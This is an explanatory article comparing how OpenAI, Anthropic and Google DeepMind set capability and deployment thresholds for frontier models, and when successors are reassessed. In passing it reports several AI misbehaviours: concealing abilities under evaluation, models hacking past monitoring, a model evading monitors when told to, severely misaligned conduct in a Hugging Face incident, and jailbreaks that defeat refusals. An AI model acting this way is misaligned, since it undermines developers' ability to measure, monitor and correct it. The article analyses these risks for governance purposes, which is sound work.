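# How AI developers decide that a more capable model is safe enough to deploy

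## What a deployment threshold is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that can do about as much as any model in existence, or more. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) build such models and often release several a year. Before each release, the company has to decide whether the model could do grave damage once outsiders can use it. Since 2023 the companies have published the rules they say they follow for this decision. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In all three, the developer describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice the help needed to make a biological weapon, and promises stronger protections for any model that has it.

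A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which protections, called *safeguards*, become compulsory. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), monitoring, limiting access to vetted customers, and securing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). A *deployment threshold* is the condition a model must meet for release. The model must either lie below the capability threshold or have safeguards that reduce the risk enough. A model that crosses a capability threshold can therefore still be released, but its developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient.

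Developers define "deployment" differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the word for the various ways of releasing a model for use outside the company. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) also counted use by the company's own staff, because an employee, or an intruder with an employee's login, could misuse a model.

The frameworks concern only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic had set nearly the same bar in 2023, but counted only damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. OpenAI sets a threshold for a risk only if the risk is also plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do using the tools of about 2021, and either immediate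 in its effects or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Political persuasion, which the 2023 version had covered, did not, and OpenAI moved it to its ordinary usage policies. A model can therefore count as "safe enough" under such a framework and still contribute to a good deal of fraud, bad advice and manipulation, which the company may or may not address by other means.

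OpenAI has two capability thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, in each of the three areas. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, explains that a model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold could open unprecedented routes.

### Why developers set thresholds in advance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the standard argument for deployment thresholds at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023. AI models improve predictably overall, he said, but nobody can predict well when a model will pick up a particular skill, and some skills are dangerous (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He asked the audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.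 The manufacturer would need to check every model for new powers and know beforehand what to do if it found one. The policies therefore take an "if-then" form: if a model shows a certain ability, the company will not release it until certain safeguards exist.

Setting a threshold in advance also gives a company time to build safeguards. Some of them, especially security, take a long time, and a company that starts only when the test results come in will have a finished product waiting while it builds them. OpenAI's first framework provided for yearly safety drills, partly to test how well its emergency responses would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture".

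Developers who write rules early have to guess. OpenAI called its 2023 levels speculative. Anthropic defined only the next level up and promised to define the one after it before training any model that reached the first. It also built in a margin for error by setting its tests to trigger somewhat before a model reached the ability that worried Anthropic. It measured this gap in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have taken to train with no improvement in methods. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold gap. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, its effective compute could then increase at most fourfold before the next test, which would still leave it short of the worrying ability.

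OpenAI similarly uses an *indicative threshold*, which is a score on a particular test, set in advance, that suggests a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Reaching that score prompts OpenAI to judge the model's capability, but doesn't necessarily lead it to conclude that the model is High.

### The two meanings of "safe enough"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, reviews the evidence on each major model and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", in the words of the 2025 announcement. A developer may use that phrase to mean that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so even a determined criminal using it without filters would gain little. Or the developer may mean that the model has the capability, but safeguards keep the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after they are applied, at an acceptable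 level.

For years OpenAI relied on its models' limited abilities as evidence that they were safe to deploy. "Until now, our models' own limitations have given us confidence," it wrote in April 2025, adding that it was close to building systems for which this evidence would no longer be enough.

In 2023, Anthropic separated the question of whether a model crossed the threshold from whether it could be released. It judged the first by the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of whether the model tended to refuse requests, because someone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for under 1% of the original training cost. Safeguards did count in the release decision. World-class experts would attack the model with its protections switched on, and Anthropic would release it only if they failed to extract anything that significantly enabled a catastrophe.

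One clear success in a test is enough to show that a model has an ability (a *rule-in*), but any number of failures may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A *rule-out*, the conclusion that the ability is absent, therefore depends on the quality of *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the most a model can do with tools, prompting, computing time or extra training. Testers commonly use a *helpful-only model*, a version that does not refuse requests, because a refusal could be mistaken for inability. OpenAI commits to testing a version with a negligible rate of refusals and the best available tools, and even then treats the result as a lower bound on what people may get out of the model later. A model may also show *evaluation awareness*, recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently. Anthropic warned in its first policy that a future model might conceal its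 abilities under some kinds of test.

Sometimes a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, so it treats the model as if it had. This is called *precautionary classification*. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on the model now known as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical, the first the company had ever placed at that level, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The case for release rested on those safeguards rather than on a claim that the model was too weak to be dangerous in this area.

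A case of that kind needs different evidence and can fail in different ways. The developer has to show how much effort it takes to get past the refusals, how quickly monitors catch a user who does, and who has access to the model. All of this can change while the model stays the same. A new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the refusals) may spread in an afternoon. Publishing the weights would weaken the case even more, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with dangerous abilities to pass its expert attack test if the weights were public. Claims that a model lacks an ability become outdated more slowly, and when they do, it is usually because somebody has found a better way to use the model than the testers had.

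The public learns which claim a developer is making mainly from the *system card*, a document published with a model that reports its safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy refers to "model cards", which cover a model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. In 2025, OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasons for deploying for major releases. For any model beyond High, it also committed to publishing information about safeguards. It reserved the right to redact or summarise. Some cards also report the work of a *third-party evaluator*, an outside organisation that tests the model, usually with access the developer grants.

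### How the frameworks developed

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. It was in the spirit of a proposal then being developed by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested whether models could act autonomously. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge was too unreliable to be of much use. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to a copy of the company's version list on Longterm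 Wiki, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026.

OpenAI's first framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and planned "early warning evaluations" to give notice before a model reached one. The safeguards in its *Frontier Safety Framework* are security measures against theft of the weights and deployment measures to control access and misuse. If a model reached the warning level before these safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as a more precise test. It also planned to weigh overall benefits against risks when planning safeguards.

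A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to do something similar. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to deploy a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme not to deploy it at all.

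Under the Seoul text, each company could define its thresholds by ability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting of use. Safeguards can bring a model back under a risk threshold, but they do not make it less able, so a company that defines its thresholds by ability also needs a standard for how much risk may remain. OpenAI faced this problem when it revised its framework.

### From a risk score to "sufficiently minimize"

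Under its December 2023 rules, OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model would get two grades in each area. For the "pre-mitigation" grade, testers would examine the model without safeguards, including copies given extra training for the misuse in question. For the "post-mitigation" grade, they would run the same evaluations with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if every post-mitigation grade was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every post-mitigation grade was high or below. In OpenAI's example scenario, a new model scores high in persuasion, the company adds safeguards, the repeat tests come out at medium, an outside audit confirms the result, and OpenAI releases the model.

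The second version, of 15 April 2025, dropped the repeat tests and the low and medium grades, which OpenAI said had played no operational part. OpenAI now measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests, and records the result in a Capabilities Report. If the model is High, a Safeguards Report has to list the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the model is Critical, the same requirement also applies during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this version too.

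In the change log, OpenAI called the old practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed", without saying why. One flaw is that a model trained to refuse will score close to zero on a test of weapons knowledge, and that score is little evidence of what happens when an attacker spends a week rewording the question. The repeat test also couldn't measure safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's first framework mentioned restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, but that restriction wouldn't change the model's score. In effect, the method made a well-guarded model look like a less capable one, which blurred the two meanings of "safe enough".

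The old ceiling at least described what it ruled out. In cybersecurity, a model that could still produce high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, even with safeguards, counted as high risk, and OpenAI could not release it. The new standard has no comparable line for when risk is "sufficiently" small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the standard "super vague" and remarks that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous ability. The objection is fair. OpenAI did commit to choosing a measure of efficacy and a passing mark for each safeguard, which is more than the first version required, but the framework gives only illustrative examples of such measures and no figure for the risk that may remain. The Safety Advisory Group and, in the end, the chief executive decide how much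 risk is acceptable.

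## What the thresholds say

OpenAI defined its capability thresholds more concretely than its standard for safeguards. The wording dates from April 2025 and remained in use after a rewrite was announced. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still grouped tests under High and Critical, in the same three areas.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI counts a model as High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. Help is "counterfactual" only if it goes beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the deadly, easily spread agents in US health authorities' top class. It is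 also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a threat from start to finish by itself. OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe, so a model's rating in chemistry depends largely on what it can do in biology.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if, given a high-level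 goal, it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

For AI self-improvement, a High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A Critical model can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI treats either of two signs as enough to show this. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks.

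High ability in any of the three areas requires security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) before using the model on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to hack its way past monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* singles out the cybersecurity thresholds as a worry because only they trigger these protections against misalignment.

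If a model reaches Critical in any category, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra was suspected of reaching that level.

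### How the three companies compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April. Google DeepMind's framework now has two tiers: Critical Capability Levels for severe harm, and new Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. For each Critical level, it recommends a security level on a scale from the research institute RAND, where higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. It also requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic already uses its "ASL-3 protections" against weapons misuse, which include classifiers, access controls, tests by hired attackers and security measures.

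| Area | Level | Ability named | Actor assumed | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI: High | Meaningful help with known threats | Novice | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release |
| | OpenAI: Critical | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle | Expert, or the model alone | Halt to development until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard |
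| | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Significant help in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophe | People with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better |
| | Anthropic: novel weapons | Replacing the scarce expertise needed to design new weapons | Well-funded team of trained scientists | Equal or stronger protections over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
| | Google DeepMind: uplift level 1 (also covers radiological and nuclear) | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Actor with low to medium resources | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |
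| Cybersecurity | OpenAI: High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | None named | Security controls; safeguards against misuse and misalignment |
| | OpenAI: Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | The model alone, with tools | Halt, as above |
| | Anthropic | No threshold | None | Nothing |
| | Google DeepMind: uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None named | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |
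| AI research | OpenAI: High | Effect of a capable assistant for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers | Security controls |
| | OpenAI: Critical | Fully automated AI research | The model alone | Halt, as above |
| | Anthropic: automated R&D | Replacing all its researchers and engineers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | The model alone, or with staff | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment checks, outside review of risk reports |
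| | Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | Speeding up AI progress substantially over historical rates | Developers who use the model | Safety case before outside release or risky internal use; security level 3 |
| | Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | Doing the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | The model alone | Same, with security level 4 |
| Loss of control | Anthropic: misaligned systems | Enough access, autonomy and subterfuge to make grave sabotage plausible | The model alone | Published account of abilities, monitoring and risk |
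| | Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Enough stealth that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of control | The model alone | Periodic risk assessments; more safeguards if needed |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind: level 1 (exploratory) | Changing beliefs and behaviour systematically where the stakes are high | None named | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |

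The thresholds differ most on cybersecurity. A model whose only dangerous ability was hacking could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without crossing any of Anthropic's. Anthropic has other rules, including its usage policy, but the document that sets its thresholds does not require any safeguard because of a model's hacking ability. Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory, while OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its framework.

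The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that adds a lot to what someone can do with a search engine may add less to what they can do with a good 2023 chatbot, so the same test result can support different conclusions.

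Some companies' thresholds depend on more than what a model can do. Google DeepMind's tracked and critical levels for weapons describe the same actors and the same kind of help, but differ in the scale of the harm. A test of laboratory knowledge can't show which level a model has reached without an estimate of what attackers would do with that knowledge. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how much people rely on a model and what it has access to, so two companies could run identical models and only one would cross the threshold.

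All three companies let their rivals' conduct affect the consequences of reaching a threshold. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it judges residual risk. Anthropic goes further by setting out what the whole industry should do at each threshold and saying that it cannot commit to doing all of it alone. It commits to delaying development only for models past its research threshold, and only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. In other cases, it says it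 would strongly consider a pause.

### The words that need judgement

*Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. OpenAI's threshold is met when a model gives novices "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's when it "significantly" helps them. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. That is a tenfold increase, but 99 in 100 novices would still fail. Someone who thinks about how many people might try will call the increase meaningful, while someone who thinks about a single attacker may not. Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" at least suggests a calculation (the probability of an attack times the damage), but nobody knows the probability.

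In cybersecurity, the difference between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds depends largely on the words "hardened" and "novel". A model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a *reasonably* hardened target, and Critical if it can automate a *novel* attack on a hardened one. OpenAI gives the use of new zero-days as an example of a novel operation. Every zero-day is new to the defenders, so on a loose reading any attack that uses a newly discovered flaw is novel. On a strict reading, the strategy must be one that human attackers have not used before, a standard very few human hackers would meet.

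The other criterion for Critical is no easier to apply. In a hypothetical test, OpenAI gives a model ordinary hacking tools and tests it on twenty well-defended web browsers, operating systems and server programs. The model produces working zero-day exploits for six, including two of the highest severity. An engineer restarts it twice when it stalls but gives no hints.

Careful readers could disagree about whether the model is High or Critical, and the framework has no number or definition that would settle the argument. One reader could class it as Critical because six is many when expert teams struggle to break even one such program, hospitals and power companies run this software, and restarting a stalled process is not help with the attack. Another could class it as High because six out of twenty is a minority, nobody tested an industrial control system, and a person did intervene. The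 second reader could also cite OpenAI's description of the danger, which speaks of exploits for "all software", and point out that the High level already covers models that automate the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. The classification matters because OpenAI could release a High model with adequate safeguards, while a Critical one would require it to halt development.

OpenAI's paraphrases vary in the same way. When it announced its doubts about Astra in August 2026, it repeated the threshold almost word for word. When it declared the model Critical in September, it said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention", and OpenAI left out the phrases "of all severity levels" and "critical systems". A model could therefore fit the September description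 and still fall short of the 2025 wording, though OpenAI may only have been writing plainly for a general audience. The looser reading led to more caution in this case, but a stricter reading could suit the company another time.

### The dispute over self-improvement

Critics object that OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement triggers too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI itself certifies whether a model has reached it.

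The complaint about lateness is mostly right. If "several months" means six, then six months at five times the 2024 pace equals two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have gone through about six generations of models before the lagging indicator was met. The leading indicator might be met sooner, but it requires a superhuman research scientist, which is by definition already better at AI research than any person. OpenAI can act earlier, because the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, but the halt has no such provision. OpenAI has no threshold between a good assistant for every researcher and the complete automation of research, although the range of ability between them is very wide.

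The critics contrast OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. Anthropic's test is also easier to trigger because it applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of progress. But automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and further acceleration must seem likely. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no factor, and it is worded in the past tense, so developers must already have used the model to speed up progress. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests may raise an alarm before then.

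OpenAI's framework supports the critics' point about measurement. It gives an example of a generational improvement but no way to measure one, and it doesn't explain what makes a research agent superhuman. Critics add that even for the best-studied trend, the growing efficiency of training methods, the range of uncertainty spans about a factor of three, so a fivefold speed-up might be hard to distinguish from noise. The GPT-6.2 card has sections on tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement, for which OpenAI lists only tests for High and some "additional informational assessments".

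Anthropic has tried harder to define its threshold precisely, which has proved difficult. In February 2026 its policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose the pace of progress. The two can differ greatly, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress. Anthropic supposes, for example, that a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. A year at double the pace would then bring two ninefold gains in succession, or 81-fold in all.

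In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools did much of the research but only kept the overall pace level, even if progress was getting harder for other reasons and the pace would have fallen sharply without them. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The decision is defensible, but it means that a company could hand over most of its research to AI and stay below the threshold, as long as its models could not yet replace the entire staff at a competitive cost. OpenAI's lagging indicator has the same property, because it also compares the observed pace with a past one. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

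The charge of self-certification is also accurate. OpenAI's advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI uses outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them and suitable ones are available. Critics noted that the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement in a similar way. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk reports in some cases once a model passes the research threshold, but Anthropic decides whether the model has passed it.

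A practical reason for keeping this assessment in-house is that the best evidence is inside the company. Google DeepMind argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own record of how much AI has sped up its work is a good guide. This is a reason to use the company's records, but it doesn't rule out having an outside auditor review them and reach a separate verdict.

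Some critics would replace the definition with a number. They propose a halt once a model's "time horizon", as measured by METR (formerly ARC Evals), passes two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. An independent body would do the measuring. This threshold would be much easier to check than OpenAI's wording, though its proponents concede that two months is somewhat arbitrary.

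Anthropic's experience is the best argument against fixing numbers early. Its 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance, but a year later it replaced them with a reasoned case that each model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger well before it was real. Anthropic had also required stronger safeguards for models that could survive and replicate unaided, and concluded in 2024 that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify them. A threshold in words keeps attention on the harm and lets a company use evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. OpenAI's August decision on Astra rested on expert assessments as well as test results.

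As a result, the decisions depend more on judgement, as the companies admit. Google DeepMind expects that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do in some form if the model had crossed the threshold.

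A threshold written in words can still be much more precise than OpenAI's. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also depends on judgement, but its footnotes describe the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes), the number of specialists whose expertise the model would replace (hundreds worldwide), and the scale of the harm (at least that of COVID-19). Readers may still disagree about whether a model meets the threshold, but they will have the same attackers in mind. OpenAI could make its self-improvement threshold similarly precise by stating what counts as a generation of models and how many months it means by "several".

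## When a stronger successor must be assessed again

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. No company can repeat every laboratory study and expert attack at that pace, and many updates change too little to justify repeating them. Each framework therefore needs a rule for deciding when an old assessment still covers a new model.

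### What triggers a new assessment

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The framework covers every frontier model meant for outside release, and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff use it. It also covers changes to an existing model that make the old reports inapplicable, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

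The assessment can be short. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and if it stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may end the assessment there. Safeguards from the previous release often carry over. But OpenAI has not committed to testing updates it expects to be minor, and without a test it's hard to see how anyone would notice an unexpected gain in capability.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in compute. It also required them every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable without a larger training run. In October 2024, Anthropic limited full assessments to models "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model qualified if its lead on tests in risky areas was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning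 and elicitation had accumulated. Under the policy as rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months. If it releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis.

Google DeepMind also started with fixed intervals. In 2024 it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its 2025 framework, it instead described testing its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. By then, triggers based on computing power were becoming less reliable. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before.

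The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets stricter conditions for relying on an earlier model's assessment. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the company's safety rules under it. A signatory may skip some work, such as bringing in outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full process. The new model must have no materially different routes to harm, and it must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk. A clearly stronger successor fails the benchmark condition, so it needs the full assessment.

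Whether a successor needs a new assessment depends as much on which earlier model it is compared with as on the size of each improvement. Five successive updates that each raise a model's ability by 10% raise it by 61% in total, though no single update looks significant. Anthropic's 2024 rule addressed this problem by comparing each model with the last one the company had fully assessed. OpenAI names no baseline for judging whether gains are "unexpectedly significant". *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, accuses OpenAI of "frogboiling", or releasing so many slightly better models that nobody reacts strongly to any of them and public reaction stops working as an alarm. This is a good reason not to rely on impressions, but a weaker objection to fixed thresholds. A model reaches a fixed threshold at the same level of ability however many updates it took, though somebody must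 still test the model to detect this.

### The argument from the predecessor

People often argue less formally that a new model must be safe because it is similar to the last one, which the company released without disaster.

When the new model is more capable, the premise that it is similar to its predecessor fails. Two models can be alike in most respects and differ in the one ability that matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529 on a biology test that asks models to predict how well altered virus shells will package. In an internal hacking test with 22 targets, however, Sol succeeded against one and Astra against ten. Judging the models similar from the biology test alone would have missed this difference in hacking ability.

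Such jumps are likely when harm requires many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has ten steps. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the whole attack about 11% of the time, while a successor that completes each step 95% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. An improvement of less than a fifth at each step makes the attack more than five times as likely to succeed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits in July but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released a model that it had rated Critical.

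Eight weeks without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if GPT-5.6 had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, there was about a 90% chance that nothing would happen before Astra arrived. The safeguards may have held, but it may also be that nobody capable tried to cause harm, or that the model was too weak to help. The last explanation no longer applies once a successor is more capable.

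OpenAI partly concedes this in a footnote to its framework, which says that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The concession is broad because the framework covers only new risks, which have hardly any track record. OpenAI's record before Astra also had flaws. Its card for the model acknowledges that earlier models behaved in severely misaligned ways in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

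### Safer than the last model, or safe enough

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows developers whether training has made some behaviour worse, and the result is easier to interpret than a score on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* paired each new model with an older one "to understand the progression of safety". But a comparison only shows that one model is safer than another, and a model must meet a deployment threshold regardless of how safe its predecessor was.

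The calculation below uses invented numbers to show the difference. Expected harm is the number of uses, times the share of uses in which the model fails, times the severity of each failure.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky uses per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Expected harm per year | 200 units | 300 units |

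The new model fails half as often as the old one, but each failure does three times the damage, so expected harm is 50% higher even though the developer could truthfully call the model twice as reliable. If society can tolerate 250 units of harm a year, the old model was acceptable and the new one isn't. If the limit is 100 units, neither is acceptable, and if it is 1,000, both are. The comparison between the models is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release the new one.

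The number of uses is also likely to grow. The blog post *Claude Mythos Alignment Welfare System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both the best-aligned model it had trained and the one posing the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to a mountain guide, since people hire better guides for more dangerous climbs. People give a more capable model harder work and more freedom, and they find its methods harder to follow. In the table, doubling the number of risky uses would bring the new model to 600 units, three times the old total.

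Even the failure rate is misleading for deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for failures and keeps trying. If a type of attack gets past one model's refusals once in 1,000 attempts and the next model's once in 2,000, an attacker needs twice as many attempts, which may mean running an automated script overnight. Halving the rate helps a great deal against accidents but perhaps very little against this attacker, unless monitors catch the attempts.

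OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by comparing it with Sol. Its tests showed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. The Astra card responds that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and says these results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". OpenAI had other grounds for the release, including new safeguards, but this comparison doesn't fully address the monitoring problem. Sol might have been a poor standard, and a model that is harder to monitor can do more damage when it does misbehave.

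### Replaying old conversations with the new model

Developers can estimate some of the numbers in such a calculation before release. In a *deployment simulation*, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how many replacements break its rules.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data, leaving out any that contained images or other media. An automatic grader labelled Sol's new replies to these conversations. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. Overall, it expected about as many violations as with GPT-5.5, with significant changes in only two categories. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health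 fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be noise, because OpenAI accepted a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing many categories.

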